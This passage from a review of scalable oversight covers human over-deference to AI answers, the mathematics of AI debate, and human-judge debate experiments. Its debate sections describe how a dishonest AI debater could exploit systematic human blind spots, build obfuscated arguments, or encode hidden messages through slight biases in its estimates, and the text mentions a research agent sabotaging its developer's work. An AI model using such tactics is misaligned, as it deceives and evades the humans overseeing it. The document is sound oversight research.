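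The main experiment gave people more time and a way to check facts. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with surgery replacing general medicine. For each question, participants estimated the probabilities, read an answer from GPT-4, estimated again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They were told that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

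| Group | Accuracy overall | First wave (67 people) | Second wave (39 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 72% | 75% |

The research questions produced no overall benefit, and in the first wave they made people slightly but significantly less accurate. In the second wave, participants earned $15 for each correct answer and the difference disappeared. The guidance tested was mediocre, since experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

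After their online research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One participant reasoned that nothing they found had specifically disputed it. Finding no contradiction is some reason to trust an answer. Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident in an answer, and research would contradict 40% of wrong answers and no right ones. If the reviewer finds no contradiction, their confidence should rise to 83%. But among wrong answers, confidence should drop sharply in the 40% of cases where research finds a contradiction, and the average log-odds should fall. This holds for anyone who weighs evidence correctly, because evidence about a false claim counts against it on average. In the experiment the average rose, so people were either missing contrary evidence they should have expected to find or giving too much weight to evidence that fitted the answer.

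A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, almost the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small, and not comparable enough with the others, to show that the AI's answer lowered good researchers' scores. Deference would still produce this pattern, since people who all rely on the same answers will all score close to 75%.

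### An earlier success that needed no error-catching

These results contrast with an influential experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Participants could chat with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which has exam questions on specialized subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. They had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

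| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The figures come from four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each task because that person did far better unaided than the others and beat the model, so their results couldn't test whether a weaker person could supervise a stronger model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers usually can't do.

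Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts. On MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. They suggest that part of the gain came from people answering on their own when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. Harder questions probably led to longer chats, so the message counts can't show that questioning the model was useless.

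The published accuracies allow a rough check of the rule. If people know the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guess the rest, their accuracy alone is k + (1 − k)/4. For this to equal 57.2%, k must be about 43%. If they defer to the model on everything else, and the model is right with probability m on those questions, their accuracy together is

k + (1 − k) · m = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

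The observed figure was 75.4%. The match shows that a gain of 18 points is possible without anyone catching an error on a question they couldn't already answer. It doesn't prove that people followed the rule, and the model was probably less accurate on questions that people couldn't answer. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points below the observed result. Besides deferring, people there asked the model for quotations and searched the story for the terms it mentioned. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and the number of messages on QuALITY.

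The rule's advantage over the model alone is k · (1 − m), which shrinks as the model improves. With k at 43%, the advantage is 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90% and less than half a point at 99%. These figures are generous because the formula assumes that the model is as likely to fail on questions people know as on any others. A better model will probably learn the facts people know, and if it gets all of those questions right, the advantage is zero.

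In the original experiment, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy when they had the model's help. On MMLU, confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Bowman and colleagues noted that participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims, and did not think their results justified relying on this method to oversee more capable systems.

### Ninety percent accuracy with no errors caught

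Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer who approves everything scores 90% and catches none of the ten errors. A more careful reviewer catches six of the errors but also rejects nine correct answers, scoring 87%. Ranking reviewers by accuracy favors the first, even though that review added nothing. Paying reviewers for each correct verdict likewise gives them an incentive to approve everything.

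In general, a reviewer who catches a share c of wrong answers and rejects a share f of right ones improves on the model's accuracy only if

c · (1 − m) > f · m

With c at 60% and the model right 90% of the time, review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly rejects fewer than 6.7% of correct answers. If the model is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.6%. Overall accuracy counts missed errors and false alarms equally, but a safety team might accept more false alarms if one missed error could be disastrous.

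Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described a related problem in a talk on AI-assisted fact-checking (*Scalable Oversight*, 2024). An overall improvement can hide that assistance makes people less accurate whenever the assistant is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports clear examples from the team's later results. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the analysis covered 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. When the fact-checker's verdict was correct, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for unassisted people. When its verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted people. The gains and losses largely offset each other, so overall accuracy did not change significantly.

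### Other decision aids and the first suggestion

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarize them, people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. These teams tended to do worse than their better member at making decisions and better at creating content. They usually outperformed both members when the person was better than the AI, and usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, in which people make decisions about systems that outperform them. In the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, the average difference between the team and its better member was not statistically significant, so the losses may not be inherent to such teams.

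Later work with a stronger model found the same imbalance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, which was not a significant increase.

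Participants also anchored on the first of the two suggestions and discounted the second, even when the second was right. Preferring the first was partly reasonable if the model listed its likelier answer first, but a second suggestion is meant to make people reconsider the first. On tedious tasks, some participants used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

### Judges who overrule the score

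Many American judges see a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on these risk scores and, by contrast, found no sign that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomized field trial, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. Several studies found that judges frequently overrode the scores. In one of these studies, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores' influence on sentences fell over time, whereas growing deference would have increased it.

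Judges are also prone to anchoring. The review cites experiments in which numbers and comparisons swayed their decisions, and studies of court records consistent with this. But judges differ from Recchia's participants in ways that would make them less likely to defer. They have professional experience, see facts that the score leaves out, and may care about punishment and deterrence as well as risk. The scores are also fairly weak predictors. Given one defendant who goes on to offend or miss court and one who doesn't, common pretrial tools give the first a higher score about 64% to 73% of the time. A person supervising an AI on questions beyond their expertise has fewer reasons to resist its answer.

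Judges who often override an algorithm's advice may be replacing it with worse evidence. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025), a minority improved on the algorithm's recommendations and seemed to make better use of information such as aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail defendants who had an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. Stevenson and Doleac found that departures from the advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants.

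### Judging before seeing the answer

To limit anchoring, a designer can withhold the AI's answer until people have formed their own view. Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which teams did worse when the AI presented its answer and reasoning before the person had tried the problem. Some of their own participants asked for facts and definitions first to avoid being primed by a false answer.

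Both of Recchia's experiments already asked for an initial estimate, and people still moved towards wrong answers. They made that estimate before doing any research, so most had little reason to stick to it. Withholding the AI's answer until after the research would be a stronger test. Even then, reviewers may guess what the AI would claim. For example, someone judging whether a generally reliable model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what it will say.

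An independent judgment can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the AI's. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 73% of the time, like the ten people without AI help, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. An expert could then examine the disagreements, which will contain 73% of the model's errors. If the reviewer sees the model's answer first and adopts it, there are no disagreements to examine. Independent review requires a full review of every question and a second look at nearly four in ten. It will help less if people and models fail on the same questions, as Xu and colleagues found they often do.

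### Showing both cases, or only the evidence

When people see arguments for both answers, the AI's preferred answer isn't the only one they see defended. In Recchia's first experiment, such arguments helped when the model was wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4% to 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Much of this advantage may depend on how often the single adviser is wrong, and a debater can also give people a misleading anchor.

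Jain and colleagues tried a simple version in which people saw two full reports, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This avoided the harm that a single report caused when the fact-checker was wrong, but it didn't help when the fact-checker was right. People may have ignored the reports.

Showing only search results and selected quotations worked better. Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. It rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, this evidence made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether a form of help still works for its current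 raters.

### Sending people only some of the answers

A system can also accept the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and send the rest to people. On all 1,918 sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Having people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving them the evidence raised it to 91.3%. People could improve on an AI that was more accurate overall because its confidence was a good guide to which sentences they would judge better.

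No person saw the sentences the AI was confident about, so its errors there went uncorrected. The published accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which roughly 125 were among those sentences. These made up about three quarters of the errors that remained in the best version, so even perfect reviewers could have raised its accuracy only to about 93.5%.

When Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks, sending selected questions to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference their study was far too small to confirm. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing questions perfectly could have added almost nine points, but the model's confidence gave little indication of which questions those were. The participants were not experts, and experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes.

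On the three datasets about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Splitting the task into parts and sending people the uncertain parts didn't help on these datasets either. When the model was told to break down a conversation in which an AI might be acting deceptively, it produced questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

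## The judge in the mathematics of debate

Splitting a task into parts helps a reviewer only if the split includes the important parts. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to raise what the first leaves out, because one wins only if the other loses. Most papers call the two systems Alice and Bob.

### From a large claim to one small question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not a full list of arguments for each place.

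Their example about prime numbers shows how far this can narrow a question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,600 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many are below 500,000. Because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge also has to check that Alice's figures add up, but never has to count the primes.

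### A perfect judge and unlimited debaters

In the mathematical version, the judge is an algorithm H that reads the question q and the debate, then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

That is, she has an opening statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁ by Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H decides in her favor.

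Irving and colleagues proved that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE this way, with a judge whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one AI's answer can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. PSPACE contains all of these, and most computer scientists believe it contains many more.

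The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that H, the judge, never makes a mistake. It also lets the designer choose a different H for each problem, but a designer can't choose a human judge's abilities. "AI safety via debate" calls its complexity results "analogies only". It also raises concerns about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. Since a debate follows a single path, Bob, one of the debaters, may have to rely on a premise that both AI systems accept and the judge doesn't. The paper conjectures that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but leaves open whether people are above it.

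"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. The errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in the debates were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The paper suggests this happened because the rules did not let debaters reveal blank pixels.

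### Human answers as independent draws

An older theorem shows that a single untrusted AI could convince a weak judge of any correct answer to a problem in PSPACE, but its proof requires the computation's code. Human judgment has no such code, and the theorem fails for computations that consult an oracle. Debate still works with an oracle, which is a large part of its appeal to theorists.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument once. The judge consults the human oracle at most once, however long the argument is.

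This proof relies on human answers in two places. The judge asks people about the disputed step, and the debaters must predict what people would say about any step. The paper acknowledges that requiring these predictions may overestimate what AI systems can do.

People often disagree, so the paper also has a version with a stochastic oracle. Each question has a fixed probability of receiving a yes, and each answer is drawn independently. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), which builds on this protocol, states explicitly that the answers are independent even when the question is the same.

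Suppose an AI is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study has this flaw, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks raters whether the flaw is there, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

How close it must be depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to people's answers. If no question's probability of a yes changes by more than δ, the probability of a final yes changes by less than K·δ. The protocol sets d = ⌈150K⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. It allows Alice an error of 1/(4d) and draws 192d² log 100 human answers. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, which the proof requires:

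- d = 150
- allowed error = 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points
- human answers for one dispute = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

With K = 2, the number of human answers rises to about 80 million. The theorem shows that this number grows with K and not with the length of the argument, but its constants should not be read as practical advice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, using different constants, which they tell readers to trust if in doubt. By a standard normal approximation, about 2 million answers would give the judge the same accuracy, so loose bounds in the proof account for a factor of ten. Most of the remaining size comes from the very small allowed error.

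Independence, which real raters often lack, is a more serious problem, since better constants won't fix it. Suppose the true rate of agreement is 75% and any two answers have a correlation of just 0.01. The standard error of the average then never falls below

√(0.75 × 0.25 × 0.01) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

This is about 26 times the allowed error. Twenty million answers of this kind are worth about as much as 100 independent ones.

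The theorem also defines the right answer by people's judgments. It guarantees that the debate will usually agree with a much longer procedure in which people judge every step that needs judgment. If most raters fail to recognize a certain flaw in a study, the longer procedure will miss it too, and a debater who predicts their mistake will win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the problem of how to handle an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

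### The cost of one wrong answer

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of a debate about a calculation of s simple logical operations. If there are about a million operations, Bob uses 20 bits to identify the one he disputes. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, which give Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. More generally, the problems that debate can solve efficiently are exactly those for which the judge needs only about log n bits, where n is the size of the input.

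The judge in this result is an exact algorithm that never misreads anything. If a judge instead misread each bit independently with probability 1%, and any misreading spoiled the verdict, it would get all 23 bits right with probability 0.99²³, or about 79%. The chance of reading a million bits correctly at the same error rate is far lower. Asking for fewer answers therefore helps with random error, but it also makes the verdict depend more on each answer.

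A systematic error is much more dangerous because the debaters can choose where to use it. Imagine an argument with 1,000 steps that need human judgment, and people who are right about 99.9% of such steps but always wrong about the other 0.1%. If these blind spots are scattered at random, the chance that the argument contains at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A dishonest Bob can look for a true step that people will reject, and that step alone wins him the debate. Alice can protect herself by writing the wrong answer people would give, but then the mistake becomes part of her argument. If the 0.1% of errors were random and independent, Bob could not predict which steps people would get wrong. A single check would fail about once in 1,000 times, and a majority vote of three people about three times in a million.

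### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Factoring large numbers provides an example. Let x be the product of two very large random primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, so both debaters know she is lying. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. To expose her, Bob has to pick an interval that does contain one. That requires factoring x, which is so hard that a common form of encryption depends on the difficulty. Bob will almost certainly pick an interval about which Alice is telling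 the truth, and the debate will end at a number that doesn't divide x. The judge checks this correctly, and Alice wins with a false claim.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out a complete argument that people could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. The debaters could instead break a claim into smaller claims as they go, without writing out the rest, but that brings back the hidden flaw.

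### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one sub-claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in the next round.

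Suppose Alice offers 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice challenges is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. Alice's reward is proportional to his error, so she earns almost nothing. Bob's estimates still imply that her original claim is false, because it needs all 100 sub-claims. The paper proves that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't profit from challenging on average, and that he can do so without using vastly more computing power than she does.

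This method puts some true arguments at a disadvantage. If a conclusion depends on all 100 sub-claims being true, Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each one. The proof that an honest Alice wins therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of changing whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all 100 sub-claims has ρ = 100. If a conclusion needs a majority of the published studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4.

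The protocol rejects arguments that aren't stable, which makes debate less useful but doesn't help a dishonest Alice. It would reject many mathematical proofs, because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. The paper suggests checking such proofs by computer and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The paper's main theorem was wrong in an earlier version. The version of July 23, 2026 corrects it and traces the error to the definition of stability, which had used conditional probabilities of the sub-claims. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim taken by itself. If one of 100 sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, each has a 1% marginal probability of being false, but its conditional probability of being false is 100% once the other 99 are confirmed. Three of the paper's authors found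 and fixed the mistake, and the corrected theorem covers fewer arguments than the original appeared to.

Human judgment enters the proof in the last round, when the judge compares Bob's final estimate with a human answer. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so it is also largest in the last round. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice can earn at most 1/256 for agreeing with Bob's first estimate of the original claim and up to 1 in the last round.

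Small biases in human answers could therefore matter a lot. Suppose Bob's final estimates are accurate, but people say yes 0.4 percentage points too often. If Alice knows about this bias, she can earn about 0.004 in the last round by claiming that Bob's estimates are too low, which is as much as the 1/256 she can earn at the start. Bob can remove this advantage by predicting people's biased answers instead of the truth, but then both debaters are trained to reproduce the bias.

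### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. After the last round, a person judges the one remaining sub-claim.

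In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if a majority of published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers are bad, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one by picking at random from her supporting papers.

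If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and he wins without checking any.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ in the stability condition. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight across all sub-claims is ρ, and Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, reversing 17 of them overturns it, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The total is about 3.9, close to the value of 4 for a large literature in which two thirds of the papers support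 the claim.

With d levels of sub-claims, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of catching a lie in each debate. For three levels:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, when two thirds of the papers support each claim | 4³ | 64 |
| Sampling, when 50 of 99 papers support each claim | 50³ | 125,000 |
| Checking all 99 papers at every level | 99³ | 970,299 |

The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for these problems can reliably catch a lie with substantially fewer than ρᵈ human answers if it treats human judgment as a black box. Improving on this would require some knowledge of how people judge, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain the equivalent of source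 code for human judgment.

The number of human answers becomes important when those answers can be wrong. An honest Alice never loses in the proof, so a single loss is enough to show that she lied. With a 1 in 64 chance per debate, it takes 293 debates to catch a liar 99% of the time. Now suppose that the person judging the final sub-claim makes a random mistake 1% of the time. The chance that an honest Alice gets through all 293 debates is

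0.99²⁹³ ≈ 5%

For Alice to have a 99% chance, the judge could make only about one mistake in 29,000 answers. A designer could instead allow her a few losses, since a liar would lose more often than an honest debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater, and their proofs still hold if a small share of the human answers are wrong.

### What stability leaves out

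The condition limits how fast small errors grow, but it does not protect against human error in general. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an error rate of 0.1% in the final answers can change the original conclusion at most 6.4% of the time. This holds even if the errors tend to occur together, because the definition limits only how often each answer is wrong. At an error rate of 1% the limit rises to 64%, and above about 1.6% the condition provides no protection.

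A bias that people share can defeat the sampling protocol even though every argument in it is stable. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers support her conclusion, but she counts as support a fifth of all papers that contain a statistical mistake no judge ever notices. Only 47% of the papers really support the conclusion, so her claim is false. When Bob samples from the papers she counts as support, he gets a bad one 30% of the time, which should be enough to expose her quickly. But the human judge approves the bad paper every time, so Alice wins even if the debate is run 1,000 times.

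The theorem remains true because the oracle's answers define which papers are correct. Stability concerns how sub-claims combine into a conclusion, so it can't guarantee that the human answers underlying those sub-claims are right.

### Good human input as a premise

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this premise explicit. It outlines how a developer could argue that an AI research agent trained through debate won't sabotage the company's work. The argument compares the debate with an impossibly long process that would explore every argument and counterargument and have judges decide every branch. It requires the debate to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process to give mostly true answers.

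The second requirement depends on the judges, and the authors list "good human input" among their key assumptions. Since people can't judge every training debate, an AI model would imitate them. The argument therefore needs limits on how far human judgments systematically differ from the truth and how far the model's judgments systematically differ from the human ones. According to the authors, random errors should cancel out during training, which is reasonable when developers average over many debates. A rule that treats one loss as proof of dishonesty would still be unreliable, because a random error could decide a single debate.

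Buhl and colleagues propose measuring the human error with trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They warn that good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers, and that nobody knows how much systematic error would be acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish. They leave the space for evidence of stability blank, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this outline.

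Narrowing a debate to one small question also allows an error that better judges may not be able to correct. Alice could use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, so that each sub-claim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge who sees only the last sub-claim can't notice the switch. Letting Bob cross-examine separate copies of Alice would help expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include this.

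### Correct verdicts and selective framing

Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, the debaters can choose which true statements the judge hears. In an example from Holland and colleagues, two AI systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice, one of the systems, can prove this honestly. But she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not part of the question. She can choose evidence that establishes the danger while hinting at that cause, and the rules don't penalize her for it.

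The paper proves a narrow version of this for doubly-efficient debate. Alice shifts each of her probability estimates slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. If each shift is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning changes by only about one percentage point. With d = 150, each shift can be up to about 0.04 percentage points. One shift reveals almost nothing, but the information grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift. With shifts of 0.04 percentage points, a debate would need on the order of six million steps to reveal most of a one-bit message, ignoring a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

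The result measures how much information the debate contains, not whether a human judge would notice or believe it. Human judges may be more vulnerable than the result suggests, because people can pick up a hint from the choice and order of evidence without doing any statistics.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over many steps. If her estimates lean in the same direction for long enough, she loses, even if each one is accurate enough on its own. The judge has to compare all those estimates with human answers, so the check uses more of the human time that debate is meant to save. It also wouldn't catch Alice if all her estimates were accurate but she mentioned the rusted bolts before the design flaw.

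## Debates put before human judges: what the experiments found

The proofs take human answers as given, so they can't show whether a person who hears two skilled debaters will side with the one telling the truth. That depends on whether lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, as the original debate proposal assumes. Researchers can test this assumption by holding debates on questions whose answers they know and counting how often judges pick the true side. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for such experiments and suggested that people play the debaters until AI systems could argue well enough.

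### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first results came in two papers from 2022, in which Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the debates run longer in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Two people who had read a science-fiction story argued over which of two answers to a question about it was right. The judge saw only their arguments and short passages from the story that the software marked as genuine quotations. Most of the debaters and judges belonged to New York University's debate team. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that just reached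 statistical significance.

Hiding the story puts the judge in the position of someone supervising a more knowledgeable AI, because nobody can work out the events of an unfamiliar story from general knowledge. Verified quotations give the honest debater evidence that the judge can trust. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer was correct. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the quotations showed judges only about 3.5% of the story on average. But many disputes that matter for AI oversight, such as what an experiment implies about a future model, have no text that would settle them.

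When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at deceiving judges. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one.

Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive by generating 16 drafts of each argument and having another AI pick the most convincing. With these debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. This is the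 best evidence for the premise, because greater skill helped the true side more than the false one, though the true side always had a text to quote.

Both teams examined the debates in which judges went wrong. The percentages that Michael and colleagues report correspond to 24 wrong verdicts, some with more than one cause:

- In 11, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.
- In nine, the judge missed a clear argument.
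- In eight, the judge ended the debate too soon.
- In seven, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition.
- In two, rhetoric or style persuaded the judge.

Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of wrong verdicts was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. Better debaters might therefore produce better verdicts. But greater skill would also help the dishonest side, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

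Consultancy is an easy opponent for debate, because few AI advisers are wrong half of the time. Dishonest human advisers fooled judges in 40% of cases, which implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. If the adviser is honest with probability h, the judge's accuracy is

0.60 · (1 − h) + 0.88 · h

This reaches debate's 84% when h is about 86%. An adviser honest more often than that would have served these judges better than debate did, provided they trusted it to the same degree. The comparison is fairer as a worst case, in which nobody knows whether a system is lying and its honesty on easy questions is weak evidence of its honesty on hard ones.

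### Judges who start with an opinion

Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues hadn't read the story being debated, so they had no firm beliefs about it and nearly always began close to 50%. Rahman and colleagues instead chose judges for their opinions, screening 650 people and selecting 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a factual claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. The human judges assessed only COVID-19 claims, and AI judges assessed the study's climate claims.

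Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten scientific and technical subjects that most of them knew little about. Each person first chose between two answers to a general question, such as whether humans have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to quote. The study kept 507 responses across five conditions, and each person judged only one claim.

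| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman, skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
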